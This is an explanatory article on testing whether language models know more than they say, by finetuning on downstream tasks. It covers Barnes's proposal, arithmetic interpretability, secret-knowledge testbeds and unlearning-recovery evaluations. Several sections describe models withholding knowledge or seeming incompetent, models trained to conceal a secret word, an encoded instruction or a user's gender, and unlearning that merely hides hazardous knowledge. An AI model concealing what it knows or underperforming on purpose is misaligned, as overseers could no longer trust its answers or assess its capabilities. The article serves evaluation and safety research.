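# Finetuning on downstream tasks as a test of what a language model knows but does not say

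## What is the downstream-task test, and what is it meant to show?

The downstream-task test is a way to find out whether a language model has knowledge that its direct answers do not reveal. An experimenter chooses a task that seems impossible without some piece of knowledge, gives the model a little training on the task, and then compares how well it does the task with how well it answers when asked for the knowledge directly. If it does the task well but answers badly, it may know more than it says. The method comes from a short exchange on an internet forum in 2021.

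Here, a model "knows" something if its network contains the information in a form the network can use. The test does not depend on whether a model has beliefs in the way a person does.

### Why a wrong answer is hard to read

Companies such as OpenAI build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed an enormous amount of text to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and gradually adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Nobody enters facts one at a time, but the network picks up spelling, arithmetic or the dates of kings to the extent that they help with prediction. In finetuning, which comes afterwards, somebody continues adjusting the weights in the same way on a small, chosen dataset. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned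 LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, describe finetuning as a way to adapt a model to a user's task or preferred style, and they warn that it can compromise the model's safety, so a change aimed at one behaviour can affect others.

Finetuning can teach a model a new capability or elicit a latent one that ordinary prompts did not bring out. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, seems to be mostly a case of teaching. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained general-purpose GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python from public repositories. On 164 hand-written programming problems, with one attempt at each, a GPT model with 12 billion weights solved none, while Codex at the same size solved 28.8%. To their surprise, starting from a pretrained model did not improve the final result, though training converged faster. They suspected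 that the finetuning dataset was too large for the starting point to matter. A score after that much training is very weak evidence of what the original GPT knew.

A network that has learned to continue text won't necessarily state what it knows. Chen and colleagues thought Codex was better described as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help the user. They therefore predicted that confused code in the prompt would lead to more confused code, whether or not the model could write good code, and their experiment with planted bugs matched the prediction. Similarly, if a factual question reads like the opening of a web page about popular myths, a myth is a likely continuation. In the same year, Beth Barnes's *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)* offered researchers money and advice for work on such failures. Barnes thought that the largest models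 of the day could probably tell common misconceptions from correct answers to fairly well-known questions. If she was right, a model that repeated a misconception might still have known the correct answer.

Developers now train chat assistants to answer questions instead of merely continuing them, which removes part of the problem but adds a new way to fail. Barnes, who had by then founded the evaluation organisation METR, told Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that a model may decline a long task that looks nefarious, perhaps with a stock phrase about being a language model. She also compared testing a model to testing a job candidate, who may fail through bad luck or a reasonable misreading of the question.

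Suppose someone asks a model for 7 + 8 and it writes 14. The model may not know the answer. It may instead have an access failure, where part of the network adds 7 and 8 correctly during longer calculations but the question on its own doesn't activate that part. Or it may be withholding, which means that it could have written 15 in reply to this same question but wrote 14. Withholding doesn't require a motive. It could result from a prompt that looks like a weak pupil's homework, or from a strategy of seeming incompetent.

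All three give the same score, and that score depends on how the experimenter collects it. When Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs from Codex for each problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems, compared with 28.8% when they sampled only one. Some of the extra successes may be luck, since the tests picked out the correct program afterwards, but the model could clearly produce many correct programs that it did not produce on the first attempt.

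It is uncertain how much capability goes unseen in this way. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said she suspected that people were using only a small fraction of what models could do. But she also gave evidence that points the other way. Before GPT-4's release, her team forecast how fast the public would find tricks that outdid the team's own testing, and the number found was at the low end of the forecast.

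### The 2021 proposal

Barnes's call for research listed experiments she wanted to see, including general methods of determining whether a model knows something. In her example, if someone could predict from the probabilities inside a model whether a line of code has a bug, the model often knows about the bug, regardless of what it writes.

In the comments, abergal, the forum name of someone who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether a simpler procedure would count as measuring misalignment. The procedure was to finetune a model on a downstream task and measure its accuracy on that task before and after. Abergal thought there might already be a good deal of such work. Barnes almost certainly wrote the reply, since the question was about what she had in mind. She answered that some work of that form would count and some would not, and she described a version that would.

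Let A be a task, such as adding one-digit numbers. Let B be a task downstream of A, meaning that doing B requires being able to do A, such as adding three-digit numbers. The experimenter finetunes a model M on B to produce M1.

Both of Barnes's comparisons measure A, which the model is never asked for directly during finetuning, while the procedure in the question measures B. Training on B normally improves the score on B, and the improvement could come from teaching as easily as from elicitation.

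One comparison is between M and M1, the same model after finetuning, on task A. For example, the experimenter trains M on a few three-digit sums and then gives both models one-digit sums. If M1 does better, and the training was too slight to have taught it the ability, then M already had the ability and did not use it. Barnes called this a demonstration of misalignment, which roughly means that a model gives a worse output than the user wants and than it could have given.

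The other is a within-model comparison of M1's performance on B with its performance on A. After finetuning, M1 adds three-digit numbers well enough to imply that it has a better grasp of one-digit addition than before, yet it does no better when asked for one-digit sums. This result counts against M1 because it uses knowledge on B that it does not produce on A.

The before-and-after comparison is invalid if the finetuning taught A, because M1's better answers are then no evidence about M. The within-model comparison still holds, because even if M1 learned one-digit addition during finetuning, it now has that knowledge and fails to give it when asked directly. Teaching is a problem for this comparison only when someone uses it to claim that the original model, M, also knew A.

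Barnes had a reservation about each. The before-and-after comparison requires the training to be minimal, and she said she had no precise definition of "minimal". Without one, anyone who dislikes the result can object that the training was not minimal, and the proposal gives the experimenter no way to answer.

Barnes was even more doubtful about the within-model comparison. She thought some version of the gap might appear by default, because M1 might have overfitted to tasks of type B. After many examples in which every prompt is a three-digit sum, a model may treat anything with a plus sign as a three-digit sum and write three digits in answer to 7 + 8. The training would then have caused its poor score on A. Barnes suggested using a training procedure under which M1 does not generally get worse at any task. She would then hope for an improvement on A, and "be disappointed" if none came.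 That is much weaker than a demonstration, and it is probably a fairer statement of what the comparison can show on its own.

### What makes a model capable of a task

Both comparisons rely on an account of capability that Chen and colleagues, including Barnes, gave in the Codex paper. Under this account, a model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. They offered two sufficient conditions for capability.

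What may be called the elicitation condition requires that people can get the model to do X by rewording the prompt, by finetuning on much less data than pretraining used, by editing the network directly, or by some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". The rewording can be slight. In her call for research, Barnes gave the example of framing a task as text to complete instead of as a question to answer, which would give a human no new information about the task.

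The dependence condition is that the model can solve some other task Y, and can solve it only by doing X.

The before-and-after comparison uses only the elicitation condition. If a light finetuning gets the model to do A, the model was already capable of A. The within-model comparison uses both conditions. If finetuning gets the model to do B, and doing B requires doing A, then the model is capable of A, whatever it writes when asked for A.

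The chain covers cases that elicitation does not. There may be facts that no prompt and no finetuning will get a model to state, and the elicitation condition can't be met for those. The dependence condition is still met if the model does something it could not do without the fact. But the chain is a longer argument, so it can fail in more ways. It needs a true claim about how B gets done and, at least where the conclusion is about M, a finetuning that unlocked B without supplying A.

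Neither condition is necessary, so a model that meets neither may still have the capability in some form that nobody has found. Barnes returned to this problem in the interview with Filan. She said she would feel much more reassured about a model's limits if it could not fit a finetuning dataset for some skill clearly necessary to the dangerous task, such as recognising that a strategy is failing or that it has made a mistake. The downstream-task test is used to infer that a model has A because it succeeds at B, whereas Barnes wanted to infer that a model cannot do B because finetuning cannot teach it A. In 2024 she had no such dataset. As far as she could see, if you can collect a reasonably large set of examples, the model usually ends up comparing well with humans on it.

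### An example with invented scores

The numbers in the following example are invented. An experimenter tests a model on one-digit and three-digit sums, finetunes it on three-digit sums, and then tests it on both again.

| Invented scores | A: one-digit sums | B: three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| M, before finetuning | 62% | 5% |
| M1, after finetuning on B | 62% | 90% |

We learn nothing from the before-and-after comparison, because M and M1 do equally well on A. So far, the rise on B from 5% to 90% shows only that the finetuning worked. The lower row is odd.

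The addition method taught at school shows why this is odd. To add 347 and 285, children add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1; add 4, 8 and the carried 1, write 3 and carry 1; then add 3, 2 and the carried 1 and write 6, which gives 632. Each column calls for a one-digit sum, and M1 gets only 62% of those right when asked for them directly. If it were equally accurate in each column and its errors were independent, it would get all three columns right in about 24% of problems (0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62). Even if the columns of any one problem were either all right or all wrong, it would reach only 62%. So if M1 uses the school method and its errors are independent, it must get about 97% of columns right to score 90% on the longer sums, compared with 62% when the digits stand alone.

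M's 5% fits this picture well enough. Three-digit addition requires both one-digit addition and carrying, and a model can know how to add single digits without knowing how to carry. In *All of abergal's Comments + Replies*, abergal remarks that a model that has memorised single-digit sums and repeats the pattern across the number would be expected to fail to carry the one. The most favourable reading of the invented scores is therefore that M already knew its one-digit sums, that the finetuning taught carrying, and that neither model reliably produces the one-digit sums when asked.

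Several things have to be true before anyone should accept that reading.

- M1 has to solve three-digit sums by way of one-digit sums. The 97% comes entirely from the school method. If the network has some other route to the right digits, a score of 90% on B implies nothing definite about A, and from the outside the two routes may look the same. How could an experimenter know which one the model takes?

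- If the conclusion is about M, the knowledge has to have been in M already. Here the arithmetic example is an awkward one. There are only 100 ordered pairs of digits, and a couple of hundred random three-digit sums would contain nearly all of them in one column or another, so that training on B displays almost the whole of A. An experimenter needs facts that the training data neither contain nor allow the model to guess, along with controls that would expose teaching if it had happened.

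- The training has to be slight, and somebody has to say how slight. A few dozen examples and 100 billion words of code are both finetuning. Between them lies the criterion that Barnes said she lacked.

- The method has to work where the answer is already known. If researchers hide a piece of knowledge in a model on purpose and finetuning on a downstream task fails to bring it to light, then a negative result on an ordinary model means little. If the method reports hidden knowledge in a model that has none, a positive result means little either.

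- The direct question has to be a fair one. An M1 that answers 7 + 8 with three digits has overfitted, and an M1 that does badly with one wording may do well with another. Once those causes are out of the way, the gap rules out plain ignorance on M1's part, but it still fits both an access failure and withholding, since in either case the model succeeds at B and fails at A. Telling them apart takes some account of why a network would use knowledge that it does not state.

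- To call the gap misalignment, finally, one has to show that M1 could have given the right answer to the direct question and could tell that the user wanted it. A score of 90% on three-digit sums does not establish either.

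## How can we know that task B needs task A?

Under the dependence condition, a model that can do B is capable of A if it can do B only by doing A. A score on B doesn't show whether the model needs A to do B. In the 2021 thread, another commenter objected that an experimenter can never learn from a model's inputs and outputs alone that B requires A. At most, the experimenter learns that B requires some result Z that logically entails the result of A. A model may compute Z and use it for B without ever working out the result of A separately.

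What a fact entails can be far from obvious. The number 8,051 entails its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people who can copy or double the number couldn't name them. The commenter argued that if everything that follows from a model's knowledge counted as knowledge, the definition would require logical omniscience. The commenter also suspected that the dependence condition was redundant. If a model can separate A from Z, some prompt or finetuning should get it to do A, so the elicitation condition already covers this. If nothing gets it to do A, the model probably isn't capable of A, unless it is deceptive. On this view, success at B shows only that the model contains enough information for A.

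Barnes agreed that the condition needs some assumptions about what the model does internally. But she hoped to set aside the case of a model that knows only "A and more", because for her purposes that was close enough to knowing A. She worried that a model might use A in a plan to outsmart people who don't know A, and a model that knows "A and more" might well realise A after a little thought or a little more learning. She also doubted that the elicitation condition covers everything, since the part of a network that works out A might influence the model's plans but not what it says.

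Her reply is convincing for addition, because anyone who can add three-digit numbers can find 7 + 8 by adding 107 and 108 and subtracting 200. It is much less convincing for factoring. A few trial divisions find the factors of 8,051, but no known method could factor the product of two very large primes on an ordinary computer in any useful time. So "close enough" depends on how much work it takes to get from Z to A, which the experimenter should report. When it takes a lot of work, the safety worry is also smaller, because the model has to do that work before it can use A in a plan.

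A model may solve B without knowing all of A. If A is one-digit addition and B is three-digit addition, the correct answers to B together determine all the answers to A, so a model that gets all of B right at least contains the information needed for A. Many other tasks lack this property. If a question is meant to be answered by first finding an actress's year of birth, and the final answer is "United States", that answer doesn't determine the year, and the model may have reached it without using the year.

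### What a score on B implies about A

In the invented example, M1 scored 90% on three-digit sums (task B) and 62% on one-digit sums (task A). A three-digit sum is right only if the digit in every column is right, so M1 must have got each column right at least 90% of the time, whether or not errors in different columns are independent.

Every wrong sum contains at least one wrong digit, so the error rates of the three columns must add up to at least 10%. Their average is therefore at least 3.3%, and average column accuracy is at most 96.7%. If the columns are equally accurate and independent, the accuracy of each is the cube root of 0.9, or about 96.5%. The gap between column accuracy and direct-answer accuracy is then about 35 percentage points, and it is at least 28 points without assuming independence.

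The same reasoning works for any task that needs several correct steps. If a task has ten independent steps, 90% accuracy on the whole task would imply about 99% accuracy on each step.

The arithmetic so far describes only the digits in the answers. To connect them to task A, an experimenter has to assume that the model finds each digit by adding the two digits above it. The tens and hundreds digits also depend on a carry. If the model carries badly, its column scores will understate its ability to do one-digit addition. The scores will overstate that ability if a wrong carry cancels a wrong sum, but this should be rare.

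The columns must also resemble the questions in A. Suppose that M1 always gets three of the 100 ordered pairs of digits wrong and makes no other errors. If every digit were equally likely, it would score about 91% on three-digit sums. But if the test of A had only eight questions and happened to include all three of those pairs, M1 would score 62.5% on A, and the whole gap between the two scores would come from the choice of questions. Here the experimenter can avoid the problem by asking all 100 one-digit sums, but for most kinds of knowledge nobody can list every question.

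### How language models actually add

Researchers can check the assumption about columns, at least in part, by looking at how networks do sums. The results give it some support, but no model in these studies simply follows the school method.

A model adding two numbers writes the first digit of the sum before the others, but that digit can depend on carries from the columns to its right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that two models that write one digit at a time, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, seem to check only the next column for a carry. That is enough for 147 + 293, because the middle digits add to 13 and must produce a carry into the hundreds. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add to 9, so they produce a carry only if the last column does, and the models appear to ignore that column. On five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern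 of carries, the models had trouble with the first digit only in the two sets where the middle digits added to 9.

The models still got the first digit right in about 95% to 98% of ordinary sums. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model following their rule would score 97.4%, but they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Nine is the most common sum, arising from 10 of the 100 pairs, so the rule would score about 95% if all digits are equally likely. That matches Mistral's score without a worked example in the prompt (94.6%) but is below Gemma's (97.1%). The pattern of errors is better evidence for the rule than the overall score is.

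If an experimenter had chosen "pass a carry across two columns" as task A, these models' high accuracy would have suggested an ability they mostly lacked. Few sums need it, and when one does, a guess is right about half the time. The researchers could see this from the models' errors, without examining the network's internals. The commenter was right that outputs can't prove that B requires A, but they can be strong evidence against a particular account of how a model does B.

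In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for neurons, the small components of a network, whose activity depends on the digits in one column. They then ran the model on one sum and replaced the activity of one column's neurons with their activity during another sum. For example, they ran it on 347 + 231, which is 578, and took the replacement activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. Replacing only the activity of the units column's neurons changed the answer from 578 to 573, as we would expect if the model handles each column separately.

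However, the swap often failed to produce exactly the predicted answer. In LLaMA 3 8B, it succeeded for 51% of sums when the researchers swapped the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the much larger LLaMA 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The researchers may not have found all the relevant neurons, or the model may have other ways to compute the same digit. The main experiments used only sums without carries, though Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

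*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model works along two paths at once. One estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. The other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two give 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. An experimenter therefore can't establish how a model does B by asking it.

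A model that adds the way Haiku does uses only part of task A to do task B. The table gives the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5. Answering "What is 6 + 9?" directly also requires the 1 in 15, which in the longer sum can come from the estimate of size.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) offers another explanation, attributing arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as the range in which the result falls. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes yet another route. These accounts may all be correct for some models or some sums. For the invented M1, the safest reading is that 90% on B makes some knowledge of one-digit sums very likely, but the 96.5% figure depends on the column assumption. Finetuning on B may also have built a new route, so the experimenter has to check which route M1 uses and can't rely on evidence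 about M alone.

### Shortcuts through two-step questions

Factual questions are more worrying than sums, because a model can often answer them correctly without the intermediate fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together in text, so the model may have learned to associate them. Or it may write "United States" because that is a common answer to questions about countries. If task A is to give her year of birth, a model can use either shortcut without being able to do A.

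To find out how much this matters, Yang and colleagues built a set of 7,232 two-step questions. They kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the training data that companies don't publish. They also asked each question with the key information removed ("in the year the person was born...") and discarded the question for any model that still answered correctly. They required models to answer immediately, without writing out the intermediate step.

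Scores were about three times as high on a similar set of questions that lacked these precautions. They also examined an older set of questions about celebrities. For 85% of those questions, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection. The figure was 100% for three of the set's 17 kinds of question, including the capital of a person's country.

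Once the shortcuts were removed, results depended heavily on the kind of intermediate fact. When it was a country, GPT-4o correctly answered 84.5% of the two-step questions whose separate facts it knew, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, the figures were 5.7% and 6.7%. The country figures are based on at most 166 questions, while questions that go through a year make up most of the set and bring the overall scores below 10%. These were among the best models of late 2024, and newer ones may do better. But an experimenter would have had very little basis for assuming that these models had reached a correct answer by way of a year.

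Yang and colleagues counted only questions for which the model knew both separate facts. The downstream-task test concerns the opposite case, where a model gets B right and A wrong, and a shortcut is an obvious way for a model to do this. A model that does not know when Johansson was born but associates her with the United States looks the same on this test as a model that knows her year of birth but does not say it.

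A low score on B is also poor evidence that a model lacks A. In 2022 Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap" in the GPT-3 models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this gap as the proportion of questions for which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong, and confirms that it persists in newer models. On these questions, the model has A but still fails at B.

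### A testbed built around a known secret

One way to avoid these problems is to build a model that has learned a fact the experimenter already knows, and to design B so that using the fact is the only sensible way to do it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues did this with three kinds of model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), training each to apply some knowledge and to deny or conceal it when asked.

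| Model | Knowledge (A) | Starting model | Examples that convey it | Examples that conceal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word: "gold", "moon" or "flag" | Gemma 2 9B | 300 conversations | 150 |
| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | 43,092 | 5,000 |
| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 225 |

The Taboo model plays a guessing game, giving hints about its word without ever writing it. The side-constraint model receives an ordinary question and a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. It has to obey the second instruction, for example by replying in Polish, without revealing it. The gender model is trained on questions about health, clothes and similar subjects, with answers that fit a user of one gender. For example, the answer to a question about daily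 iron is 18 mg in the female version and 8 mg in the male one. No example states the user's gender, so the model has to infer it. It is also trained to answer "What is my gender?" by saying that it can't determine such things.

To dilute any general bias towards the secret, Cywiński and colleagues also mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat.

They then used a downstream task to show that each model had absorbed its secret. For the gender model, the task was 400 questions, each with two possible answers, one right for women and the other for men. A typical question is which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. Nothing in the question reveals the user's gender, so a model that hasn't learned it can only guess.

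The floor was the accuracy of the original Gemma, before the training. The ceiling was the same model's accuracy when the prompt stated the user's gender before each question. Any errors it still made must come from difficulty with the questions themselves. Without being told the gender, the untrained models scored at or near chance, about 50% with two possible answers. The trained models did far better, with scores comparable to the ceiling.

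It is better to measure the baseline score than to assume it. If Gemma already assumed every user was a man, it would get all 400 questions right under the male answer key and none under the female one. Someone who tested only a male version would then conclude that the training had done nothing. Training a version for each gender guards against this mistake.

Cywiński and colleagues ran the same kind of check on the other two models. They asked the Taboo model to choose any word and give a hint about it, collected 1,000 hints, and had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 100 how clearly each pointed to the secret word. They gave the side-constraint model 20 encoded instructions absent from its training, each with 10 different questions, and had another model rate how well it obeyed them. The baseline for this second check is less clear, since the original Llama could already decode some Base64.

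Direct questions revealed very little by comparison. A smaller language model, the auditor, read the replies and guessed the secret. It guessed correctly 50.5% of the time from the gender model's replies to questions that pressed it for the secret, which is no better than chance. It identified the Taboo word 1.1% of the time. It had five guesses at the encoded instruction, and the best of them averaged 13.4 out of 100 for similarity to the real instruction.

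This is nearly the within-model comparison that Barnes proposed, with B close to its ceiling and A close to chance. It is not evidence about the original Gemma, which did not have the secrets. Even here, B does not depend entirely on A. One of the 400 questions asks whether the user's recommended iron intake is above 15 mg or around 8 mg, and the training data include a question about the same thing. A model could remember the number without having any general idea that the user is a woman. The question about chromosomes is harder to explain this way, unless the training data also included something similar. The Taboo model might likewise reuse hints from its training without representing the word. The usual way to guard against this kind of leak is to test with held-out facts, which appear nowhere in the finetuning data.

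### Making the dependence claim stronger

The simplest improvement is a better B. An experimenter can take out the part of the question that leads to A, as Yang and colleagues did when they removed the person's name, and drop any question that the model still gets right. It is also better to use several tasks that need the same fact, because a shortcut for one may not work for another. A shortcut from Johansson to the United States won't help the model answer who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year she was born. But these methods only rule out shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

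A more direct approach is to remove A inside the network and see whether the model gets worse at B. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified groups of internal features, or patterns of activity, for Dallas, for Texas and for the idea of a capital. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features dropped and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

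The replacement is the more informative experiment. Damage to a network can spoil B for many reasons, but we would expect the specific wrong answer "Sacramento" only if the model goes through the state to reach the capital. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that the model used one-digit addition in a task that doesn't look like arithmetic, completing the year in a journal citation. The features for 6 + 9 were active during the task, and putting in the features for 9 + 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

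Removing A can also give a misleadingly negative result. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. If B survives the removal of A because of the shortcut, then B doesn't strictly require A, but the model may still have been using A before the removal. For the downstream-task test, actual use is probably what matters, so the strict "only" in the dependence condition is stronger than a safety researcher needs.

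Researchers can also look for signs of A while the model does B. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and checked whether the model internally recalled Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name. For some types of relation, they found the two-step pathway in over 80% of prompts, though on average the evidence for the second step was moderate. The later shortcut-free study found traces of the middle fact more often for countries, where the models also scored higher, than for years.

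In the gender model, Cywiński and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into components that people can label. When the auditor could read descriptions of the active components as well as the model's replies to ordinary questions, it guessed the gender correctly 85.4% of the time, up from 51.8%. The same procedure on the original Gemma gave 50.0%, so the information came from the training, not the tool. This control is necessary because internal methods had looked unrealistically effective on the Taboo model in an earlier version of the work, which left unrelated chat out of the training data. Even with this control, reading the components shows only that the fact is present, and an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it for task B.

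These methods are still laborious and work on only some prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. If an experimenter could reliably trace A in every answer, there would be little need to finetune on B. It is more practical to trace a sample of M1's answers to B, including some wrong ones, and to rely on the score for the rest only if the sample shows that M1 used A.

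## Which controls show that finetuning revealed knowledge instead of teaching it?

Even when task B needs task A, M1's success at B doesn't show whether the finetuning revealed the knowledge or taught it. Much of the work on this question comes from research on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove some of a model's knowledge, such as how to build a weapon. Afterwards the model answers questions on that subject badly, and researchers want to know whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

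### Why fast relearning proves little

One test is to train the model on the lost facts again and count the steps or examples it needs, which is called its relearning time. Finetuning can bring back answers that prompts can't. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Yi-6B scored 0.03% on the forgotten material, even when the questions were paraphrased or came with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training. Relearning raised the score to 78.21%, almost exactly its score before unlearning.

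A model can also learn facts it never knew, and a relearning time doesn't show how long learning them from scratch would have taken. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) calls this the lack of a reliable baseline. If a model relearns 100 dates in 50 steps, that is strong evidence that it still knew them when a similar model that never knew them needs 5,000 steps, but almost no evidence when the similar model needs 60.

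Relearning time also depends on things other than knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that models tended to need fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. Some developers train models to resist later finetuning. Deeb and Roger tried one such model and, after a long search for training settings, recovered as much from it as they got by finetuning the original. So slow relearning doesn't show that knowledge is absent, either.

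Feng and colleagues also cite a more convincing case from earlier work. After unlearning, a model scored 29.9% on almost 1,300 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Finetuning on five examples of material it was supposed to keep raised its score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. The content of the examples matters more than their small number, because five examples of other material can hardly contain the answers to over a thousand questions.

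### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger turned this idea into a general test. They start from a strict definition of removal, which they illustrate with the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949, and that a developer had trained a model in that world and then applied the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removes the fact, the final weights should give no clue about which world the model came from. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure. The fact is gone if and only if

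I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, or how much one quantity tells us about another. The weights may still vary because training involves chance, but the variation must not depend on the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that are independent, in the sense that someone who knew all but one could not feasibly guess the last, and split them at random into two sets, T and V. They then do the following:

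1. Apply the unlearning procedure to both T and V.
2. Finetune the model on T alone, which they call retraining on T.
3. Test the model on V.

Since T says nothing about V, any answers to V that come back must have been in the weights. Retraining on T brings them back if it undoes a general habit of hiding facts of that kind. To summarise the result, they use a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

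Retraining the original model too allows for anything that practice with the question format adds.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and four sets of facts. Each run retrained a model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157.

| Dataset | Content | Source of the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
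| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped so that the groups share little | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with near-duplicates removed | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random years of birth | Finetuning by the researchers |

They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model away from the facts it should forget while training it normally on other text. RMU disturbs the network's internal activity on the relevant prompts. The third method trains the model on random incorrect answers. The main results include only versions of the model that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the knowledge they were supposed to retain.

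For the three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Gradient difference and RMU had lowered the scores a lot, so the high recovery rate means they had mostly hidden the facts without removing them. Training on incorrect answers had lowered the scores less, so there was less to recover.

On Random Birthdays, however, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so if the original model scored 90%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 28%. A rate below 35% may therefore mean that almost none of the knowledge came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution about experiments that plant a secret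 by finetuning and then look for it.

An earlier version of that dataset accidentally included a few names twice, with different birthdays, and with that version retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered it. It isn't obvious how a second, different birthday would give away the first, so experimenters can't count on spotting every link between facts that could spoil the test by reasoning alone.

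Recovering V is much stronger evidence than failing to recover it, because retraining on T might leave V hidden if the model hides each fact separately. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then changed only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays but not others, so the suppressed ones must still have been present in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays had fallen to 35%, and retraining on T quickly raised it to 83%. This is reassuring, though they aren't sure it carries over to more natural cases.

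### What later unlearning work has changed

The 88% figure describes methods from 2024, but many methods still failed similar tests a year later. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining on a tenth of the forgotten items raised accuracy on the rest from 0% to over 60% in the worst case. Some newer methods do much better.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trained a small Llama model to answer "No idea" to 100 questions on five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials. The questions are open-ended, so a model is very unlikely to guess the answers. The original model could answer 76% of them in at least one of several wordings, and the unlearned model none. After Singh and colleagues retrained the unlearned model on the questions from two topics, it answered 5% of the questions on the other three after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. They also finetuned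 a model unlearned with gradient difference, and its score rose from 2% to 51%. Teaching can hardly explain that rise, because the finetuning data was unrelated to any of the topics.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the retraining test on Llama 3.1 8B, whose original accuracy on Years was 68.4%. The table gives the results for RMU and MLP Breaking, another method that disturbs internal activity, each with and without two recent additions called CIR and MCU.

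| Unlearning method | Accuracy on Years after unlearning | Accuracy on V after retraining on T |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% |

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) measures recovery as the rise in accuracy instead of as a ratio. By that measure, RMU with the additions looks better than MLP Breaking with them because its accuracy rises by 2 points instead of 5, even though its final accuracy is higher. An unlearning method that did nothing would show no rise. It seems better to report the final score alongside the original model's score and chance. On that scale, plain RMU ends with about 91% of the original model's margin over chance, and MLP Breaking with the additions ends with about 14%.

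It is harder to say whether the newer methods remove facts or hide them better. Xiao and colleagues argue that older methods mostly change patterns of activity that many facts share, so retraining on a few facts reverses the change for all of them. Their own method targets patterns more specific to individual facts. But Deeb and Roger expected their test to fail in a similar case, because retraining on T might leave V hidden even if it was still in the weights. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that the newer methods resist this kind of attack than that they remove the knowledge.

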